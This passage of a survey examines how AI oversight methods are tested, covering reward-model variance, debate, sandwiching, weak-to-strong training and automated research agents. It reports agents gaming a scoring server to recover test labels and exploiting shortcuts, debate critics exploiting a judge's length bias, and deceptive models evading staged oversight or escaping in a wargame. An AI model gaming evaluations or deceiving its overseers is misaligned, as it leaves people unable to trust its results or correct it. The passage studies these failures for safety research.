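where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the response and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. For the good response, the rate is $\tfrac13 \times 0.4 = 0.133$ with the first reward model and $\tfrac13 \times 0.01 = 0.0033$ with the second, which is 40 times slower.

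Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance of a response's reward from $\bar r$. It is 0.107 for the first reward model and 0.000067 for the second, a ratio of 1,600. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

With everything else equal, this minimum is about 12 times as long for the second reward model.

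In this example, a developer could fix the problem by multiplying the second model's scores by 40. Razin and colleagues therefore put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale. Rescaling doesn't help if a reward model gives clearly different scores to responses that the policy almost never generates but nearly equal scores to those the policy usually generates. Whether this happens depends on the policy, so training with the same reward model can improve one policy quickly and another slowly.

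Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five ordinary proxies and also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by pushing the true scores closer together without changing their order. This model improved the policy much more slowly than proxies that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which deliberately included an accurate model that improves the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best with the gain, at 0.94.

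For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy worked better than training directly on the true reward. With longer training, though, the gains from proxies levelled off earlier and could reverse. High variance also did not make up for poor accuracy. One publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training on it raised its own score the most, but the true reward did not rise to match.

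A reward model's mistakes can sometimes speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). Suppose an excellent response has true reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre one has reward 0.5 and probability 30%, and the rest have reward 0. The average reward is 0.16. By the formula above, training pushes the mediocre response up at a rate of 0.102 and the excellent one at only 0.0084, so the policy can get stuck on mediocre responses for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, training pushes it down slightly and pushes the excellent one up at a rate of 0.0099.

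An accuracy test would count that helpful mistake as a failure. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that weight each mistake by how much it should harm training. These measures usually predicted the results of policy training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models often write down their reasons before giving a verdict, so the reasons can be checked too. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models that scored almost the same on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, for instance, RRM-32B agreed with the labels 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. Lai and colleagues used each model to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B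 got much worse.

They suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic, and the worse one is a clinical lecture. A judge picks the sympathetic response, but gives the reason that its bullet points make it easier to read. An accuracy test counts this as correct, but a policy trained by such a judge would learn to write bullet points.

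To measure this, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. *Spurious correctness* is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match. On HelpSteer3, it was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The *fidelity score* counts a judgment as correct only if the verdict and the reasons are both right:

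$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

This gives 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B, a clear difference where accuracy showed almost none. Across the reward models they used for training, Lai and colleagues calculated how each score correlated with the average result of the trained policies:

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
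| Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

These correlations come from only a few reward models, several of which Lai and colleagues had trained themselves. On HelpSteer3, the models' accuracies were all between about 73% and 76%, and scores so close together can't predict much. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also checked the reasons against them, although Lai and colleagues compared its checks with those of human annotators. For two of the datasets, it wrote each explanation after seeing the correct label, so the references are plausible justifications, not records of why people preferred a response. A judge that gave a different but valid reason could therefore lose points.

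An intervention by Lai and colleagues provides better evidence. When they trained Qwen3-14B as a judge by rewarding it for correct verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required its reasons to match, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. The policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the first. Checking the reasons appears to improve the reward model, but it also gives the model a new target to optimize. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows that a model can learn to change its written reasoning without changing its behavior.

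Lai and colleagues found that most models that reasoned at length before judging had less spurious correctness than their faster versions. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that judges giving only a verdict usually trained better policies. Both findings may hold, since the two studies used different tasks and measures of success, but developers can't yet assume that training against a judge with better reasons will produce a better policy.

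### Whether the outcome is another known-answer test

Researchers who study reward models treat the quality of the trained policy as the outcome that matters. They can only calculate a correlation with that quality in cases where they can score the policy. Gao and colleagues and Razin and colleagues used a gold reward model to do this, and Malik and colleagues used tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and similar skills. A correlation of 0.95 therefore means that one score based on known answers predicts another. Applying it to policies whose work nobody can check requires assuming that the correlation still holds.

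The conclusion depends on which outcome is measured. The best policy in the experiments by Lai and colleagues raised its average over eight tests from 53.9 to 61.7. All of the improvement came from three tests of general conversation, which language models grade. On the other five, which cover mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions, its scores fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The average can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The policy may have become much better at conversation, where there was more room to improve. It may also have learned to write what language models rate highly, since a language model had trained it.

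Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, object that earlier studies judged policies by indirect measures, such as unrelated question sets or a language model with a generic grading prompt. In their benchmark, both responses to a question are generally good, but only one meets the particular user's needs. The best reward model chose correctly in at most 75.9% of cases in any subject area, partly because the main test does not identify the user to the reward model. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts the results of best-of-n and PPO better than earlier benchmarks do. They measured those results with the same kind of personal criteria they had used to create the labels, which makes the results more relevant but also helps to explain why the benchmark agrees with them.

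A more direct check would be to have people compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's on the tasks the developer cares about. This would reveal a reward model that favours length or bullet points, because readers can see that a longer answer is no better. It would not have exposed the robotic hand, because evaluators could not tell from what they saw whether it was holding the ball.

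## Debate and assisted judging tested with the answers withheld

Scalable oversight methods help people judge what they can't judge alone, such as whether a robotic hand is holding a ball. The help often comes from the same AI systems that people are trying to judge. Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers somebody knows by withholding those answers from the judges.

### Sandwiching

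In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to run such tests, called *sandwiching*. The experimenters choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to train or judge the model with help from the method being tested. The experts take no part until the end, when the experimenters use their answers to score the result. In Cotra's examples, people who can't program supervise a model that writes code, and people who speak only one language supervise a translator.

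In one question from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. The two options were identical except that one used the word *klaku* and the other *krixa*. Participants read an AI model's answer, which chose the first option because it translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream". Someone who knows no Lojban can't tell whether the model made these meanings up. Some participants also received a list of things to check, written by the model, which began with the exact meanings of the two words. Everyone then had about 20 minutes to research the question online before giving a final probability for each option. A Lojban expert had written the question, so the experimenters could score the result.

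The bridging assumption is that non-experts judging a model that experts can check are like experts judging a model that nobody can check. The Lojban question shows one way this can fail. Participants can look up *klaku* because people who know the language have written about it online, but nobody has written a reference work for questions that no expert can answer.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of sandwiching in 2022. Participants chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions, some about factual knowledge and some about long texts. They did better than the model alone or people working without it. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

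Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were *less* likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 75% right whether or not the person knows the answer. This strategy scores 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%, which beats the model without anyone catching its mistakes. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

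Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with 192 participants, on questions about law, medicine and Lojban that few of them could answer. Participants got 55% right unaided and 71% after talking to a model. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting them.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. A typical experiment has five steps:

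1. The experimenters take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two copies of a strong model.
2. Each copy argues for its answer.
3. Over one or more further rounds, each copy reads the other's earlier arguments and replies to them.
4. A judge, who is a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer.
5. The experimenters check the judge's choice against the known answer.

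Developers who use debate for training leave out the last step. They reward whichever debater the judge prefers and hope that the model learns to argue for the truth because the truth usually wins. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that this relies on truthful arguments being easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is looking for flaws.

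Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a randomly assigned answer without an opponent. Consultancy is easy for debate to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. *Open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it chooses, is harder to beat because current models usually choose the right one.

### Hiding a text compared with a gap in skill

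In 2024, Khan and colleagues asked questions about long passages that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate helped both human and model judges more than consultancy did. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but in consultancy a more persuasive model made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. In many of these tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was less capable. The gains over consultancy were smaller. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate offered little benefit in these tasks over asking the judge to answer directly, and could reduce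 accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

When the judge can't see the text a question is about, debaters can easily help by reporting what it says. For example, if the question is why a character in a story left home, a debater can report the relevant passage. Debaters can't help in this way when the judge is deciding whether a proof is valid, because the judge has already seen every line. A debater can point to line 12, but the judge still has to work out whether it is wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

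Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to test debate on questions with known answers, because anyone who reads the text can give the correct answer. But the judge in these tests lacks information rather than skill. People overseeing a system far more capable than they are may lack both, so success with hidden texts is weak evidence that debate would help them.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

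Elasky and colleagues tested debate with only the correct answer hidden. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Automatic tests supplied the ground truth. The table's solve rates show how often each model solved the problems alone. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, compared with open consultancy.

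| Task | Debater (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

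The difference in solve rates doesn't predict the gain, since the first two pairs have almost the same difference but only the first benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

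They suggest that developers test for these two conditions before relying on debate. However, measuring whether a critic recognises correct solutions better than a judge does requires solutions that someone has already marked. On a task where nobody can mark solutions, developers would have to assume that the critic's advantage carries over from tasks where somebody can. The rule is also tentative because it is based on only five pairs.

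Another approach is to add layers of criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that judging a critique may be easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique may be easier still. On difficult school mathematics questions, people answered 43.8% correctly alone and 68.8% after comparing two answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was itself right 63.3% of the time. Adding the model's critiques of those answers raised human accuracy to 70.3%, and adding critiques of the critiques lowered it to 65.6%. If each human score comes from 64 judgments, as seems likely from the percentages, people made one more correct judgment with the first layer of critiques and three fewer with the second. Comparing answers clearly helped, but the results don't show that adding critiques does.

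### People and models as judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

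The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less convincing. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance with fewer than 100 people in each group. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. With individual judgments combined in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

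Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. With no belief planted in the prompt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, whereas many of the human judges had not encountered them. If so, the human result resembles those of the hidden-text experiments more than it first appears to.

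The debaters in all of these experiments were models prompted to debate. Training could change the result, because a debater learns whatever persuades its particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers to measure progress but not to reward the model. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. When the model also learned to critique its own solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

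The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

This success required a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers could recognise this as a fault because they knew most of the solutions were correct. Without known answers, a critic that nearly always wins might be exploiting the judge, or it might be right that the solutions are bad. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem, but they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated error.

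The evidence up to late 2026 supports debate most strongly where it gives judges information they lack. When judges can already see everything, debate helps some judges but not others. Training with debate has worked on mathematics, after adjustments that researchers could check against known answers.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. A judge that believes whatever a model tells it will be very accurate on simple questions, because current models usually answer them truthfully. But such a judge provides no oversight, since a model that began to lie would get the same reward.

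They propose measuring how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth. Let $p_\top$ be the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and $p_\bot$ the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that instead. The *agent score difference* (ASD) is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the model, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

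Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a score based on squared errors, which simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$, with a maximum of 2. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as debaters, some of which had a calculator. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge who heard no arguments and about 0.3 to 0.4 for consultancy. In probability, the truthful side led by about 0.7 with debate and 0.6 with no arguments. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore large mainly because consultancy did so badly. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model, seems to have made the judge easier to mislead.

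The benchmark needs known answers to tell which side is truthful, and models that act honestly or dishonestly on request. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, assume that current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. They also accept that methods which do well in such experiments may work only where ground truth is available.

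### Extending the curve to stronger models

Researchers could try to bridge the gap by measuring how oversight changes as models improve, then extending the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the probability that the overseer wins is

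$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compare them with general ability, estimated from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, then level off when more ability no longer helps. The slope of the line shows how much a player gains from being more capable.

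They also consider oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would have about a 51% chance of all succeeding. The table shows their estimates for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
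|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after reading both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by choosing at random, although debate looks far better than the others.

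The trend for debate looks more hopeful. More capable judges won more often, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult. Better judges may have won more often because they knew more of the answers, which would not help with questions that no judge can answer.

Engels and colleagues obtained the curves from games in which they could tell who had won. Extending them to systems stronger than any existing model assumes that the lines stay straight, that neither side reaches a plateau, and that models told to deceive resemble models that deceive without being told to. It also assumes that a mistake at one stage doesn't make later mistakes more likely, which is unlikely to hold because a deceptive model that is wrongly approved becomes the next overseer. The percentages are best read as comparisons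 between games under these assumptions, not as estimates of how often people would succeed in controlling a much more capable system.

### Biased judges

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 people to answer 48 questions each, including the one about the funeral. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After reading the model's answer and researching the question, they became, on average, more confident in that answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group paid $15 for each correct answer. Participants may have checked a few of the model's claims, found them true, and taken that as support for its conclusion.

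Participants who received the model's list of things to check were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Another ten people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI output, also averaged 73%. That group is too small for a precise comparison, but its result gives no sign that the model's answers made people more accurate.

Developers could hide the model's answer from the judges, as debate experiments often do. This may not be enough, because a judge assessing whether a highly capable model is aligned already knows what the model is likely to claim, and may expect it to be right because it usually is. Reading arguments for both sides might help. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who did so were more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall.

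Debate also lets each side exploit a judge's other biases. Liu and colleagues wrote debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to earlier information. Among 369 human judges, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This average includes rewrites for both sides, so the tactics were not just making true arguments clearer.

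The typical effect of such tactics may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge. They also never gave the tactics to both sides at once, and two equally manipulative debaters might cancel each other out. But training rewards a debater for whatever persuades its judge, so keeping only the manipulation that worked is a reasonable imitation of what training might do.

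### What the theoretical argument assumes

Supporters of debate can reply that their case rests on theory as well as experiments. In theory, a weak judge can settle a dispute between much stronger debaters because the judge doesn't have to check everything.

Suppose a debater lies about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false. The opponent picks a false one and asks for the totals of its two halves, and so on. After ten rounds, the two debaters disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge catches the lie by checking ten small additions and one entry.

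Theorists have extended this idea to much harder problems. Elasky and colleagues describe one result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. If a proof like this applied to real debates, developers would have a reason to trust debate on questions nobody can answer, even if those questions did not resemble the ones in an experiment.

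It would also make many of the experiments less decisive. Models prompted to argue for three rounds are not the skilled debaters the theory assumes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no benefit from longer debates, but they point out that the theory predicts a benefit only for problems harder than the ones they tested. Results from such tests therefore neither confirm nor refute the argument.

However, the argument assumes that judges decide the last small question correctly, and that any mistakes they make don't follow a pattern a debater can exploit. A judge who misreads one number in 100 at random gives a lying debater little help, but if the judge always reads a 7 as a 1, the debater can reliably win by steering the dispute towards a 7. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's preference for long critiques was a weakness of this sort, and the critic found it during training.

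A claim must also break down into parts that the judge can check, and an honest debater must be able to find the part that is wrong. A dishonest debater may produce an *obfuscated argument*, which is persuasive but too difficult for the judge to evaluate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed a form of debate meant to reduce this risk. Developers must also assume that training produces models that debate well, since an honest strategy that wins in theory doesn't help if the model never learns it.

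The theoretical argument therefore replaces the bridging assumption that the hard question resembles questions with known answers. Developers must instead assume that judges are reliable on the small questions where debates end. This assumption is easier to test, because small questions can have known answers even when the large one doesn't. A test would have to use the small questions that trained debaters choose, since a debater looking for a judge's weaknesses won't pick them at random. It would still miss disputes that never reduce to one small question, such as whether a model has a hidden goal when the evidence is many overlapping signs.

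## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Debate and assisted judging try to improve people's judgments before developers rely on them. Developers could also accept that the judgments will be flawed, train a model on them anyway, and hope that it learns what the judges meant without copying their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to test whether this works on existing models. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. Flawed labels might be enough to bring out that knowledge, because they don't have to teach the model anything new.

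### A small model in place of people

A direct test would need a system that is better than people at the task. Burns and colleagues used a small language model to stand in for people and a large one to stand in for the superhuman system:

1. They fine-tune the small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
3. They fine-tune the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
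4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, the *ceiling*, is an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that is only as accurate as its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

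Measuring any of these accuracies requires correct labels, and measuring the ceiling requires enough of them to train a model, but target cases have none. A developer could count how often the student disagrees with the teacher, but that wouldn't show which one is right. Suppose the teacher is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student disagrees with it on 15. The student could be right on as few as 45 or as many as 75.

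### What the students learned

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of about ten million. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, PGR was above 0.2 even when the teacher was far weaker than the student, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. The worst results came from training reward models for ChatGPT, the task closest to how developers align chatbots, where PGR was usually about 0.1.

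Changes to the training helped in some settings, but no single change helped in all of them. One change rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end. But Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to find that moment, so they call this "cheating". A stopping rule based only on the teacher's labels did worse by 0.10. Developers who optimise against a reward model have the same problem deciding when to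 stop.

More weak labels would not solve this. With unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that lead to similar advice, to use a well-calibrated teacher and avoid training the student for too long. The strong model can also correct the weak labels before training. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified version of the problem, that both approaches leave an error that no amount of data removes. An idealised procedure removes it, but may be impractical for real tasks.

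### How the analogy differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and supervising a superhuman system, and think both could make their results too optimistic.

**Future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors.** They will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. They could therefore learn to give the answer a human judge would give, even when the judge is wrong. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small language models, and larger students copied their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones did.

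**A model's superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out.** The students had probably read examples of people doing similar tasks, such as answering simple science questions online, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a model to read. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of whether a student needs such examples. They took an image model that had never seen a category label and trained it on the labels of AlexNet, a much older image classifier. It did considerably better than AlexNet, so a student can outperform its teacher without having seen such examples, at least when classifying images.

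Weak models may also make different kinds of mistakes from people. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results are similar to those from weak-model supervision.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to AI agents. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The models had to decide which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Part of the test set came from the same sources as the training data, and the rest came from other benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

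Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a total of 800 agent-hours costing about $18,000, and their best method reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings on a forum. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR less than three times the researchers'.

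Many of the methods worked by deciding which weak labels to trust. One, which reached 0.93, favoured examples where the teacher's label agreed with a consistency probe on the student's activations. It then adjusted the student so that swapping the order of the two responses didn't change its preference. Another, which reached 0.78, used the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's preference to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong, then trained the student on the corrected labels.

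Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, changing only their settings. The better one reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's judgment before training, which was much worse for code.

Finally, they tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which responses people found helpful. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had reached 0.78. The failure is therefore only indirect evidence about the method that reached 0.97. They suspect the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and letting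 it reason first might have worked better.

### How a test set becomes training data

The agents had no correct labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and get a PGR back, which let them recover labels. Suppose the test set has 1,000 items, the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%. One more correct prediction raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.005. An agent can therefore change one prediction, resubmit, and infer the correct label from whether the score rises or falls. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure about.

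Scores can also become misleading when agents try many methods. On the same 1,000 items, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy of a student with a true accuracy of 75% by about 1.4 points, or 0.07 in PGR. If agents submit 100 equally good students whose chance errors are independent, the highest score will typically be about 0.17 above the students' true PGR. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this.

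Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Limiting submissions stopped the agents' tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the same tricks. Burns and colleagues had also scored their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

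Luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, since the best method also did well on mathematics. But the agents chose that method by its score on the chat test set, so its scores on mathematics and code are a better guide to how it would do on new data.

Agents found other shortcuts on the mathematics and coding tasks, so the researchers developed methods on the chat data instead. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could choose it and ignore the teacher. In coding, agents grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote tests and ran the code. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

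Some of these shortcuts also worked on test data that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training data. The coding test used harder problems and the mathematics test used competition problems, but neither change removed the patterns that the agents had exploited. Testing under a distribution shift reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working after the shift. A model that writes better code than another on easy problems will probably do so on hard ones too, so knowing which model wrote a solution still helps.

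### Several benchmarks and a hidden one

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported methods that held up much better, but on a different task. Its agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small models to avoid ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. There was no weak teacher, and the score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed.

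Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of this gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For example, the method for deception came from work on a Gemma model with two billion parameters and also worked on one 4.5 times as large. In audits with Petri, the selected methods almost always did better than no training.

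Chen and colleagues made the score harder to exploit in several ways. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't recover labels by changing one answer at a time. A separate model read their code before each training run. The agents also had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the score was the geometric mean of the gains. A method that closed 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would score 9%, compared with 41% under an ordinary average. The researchers still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same training in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

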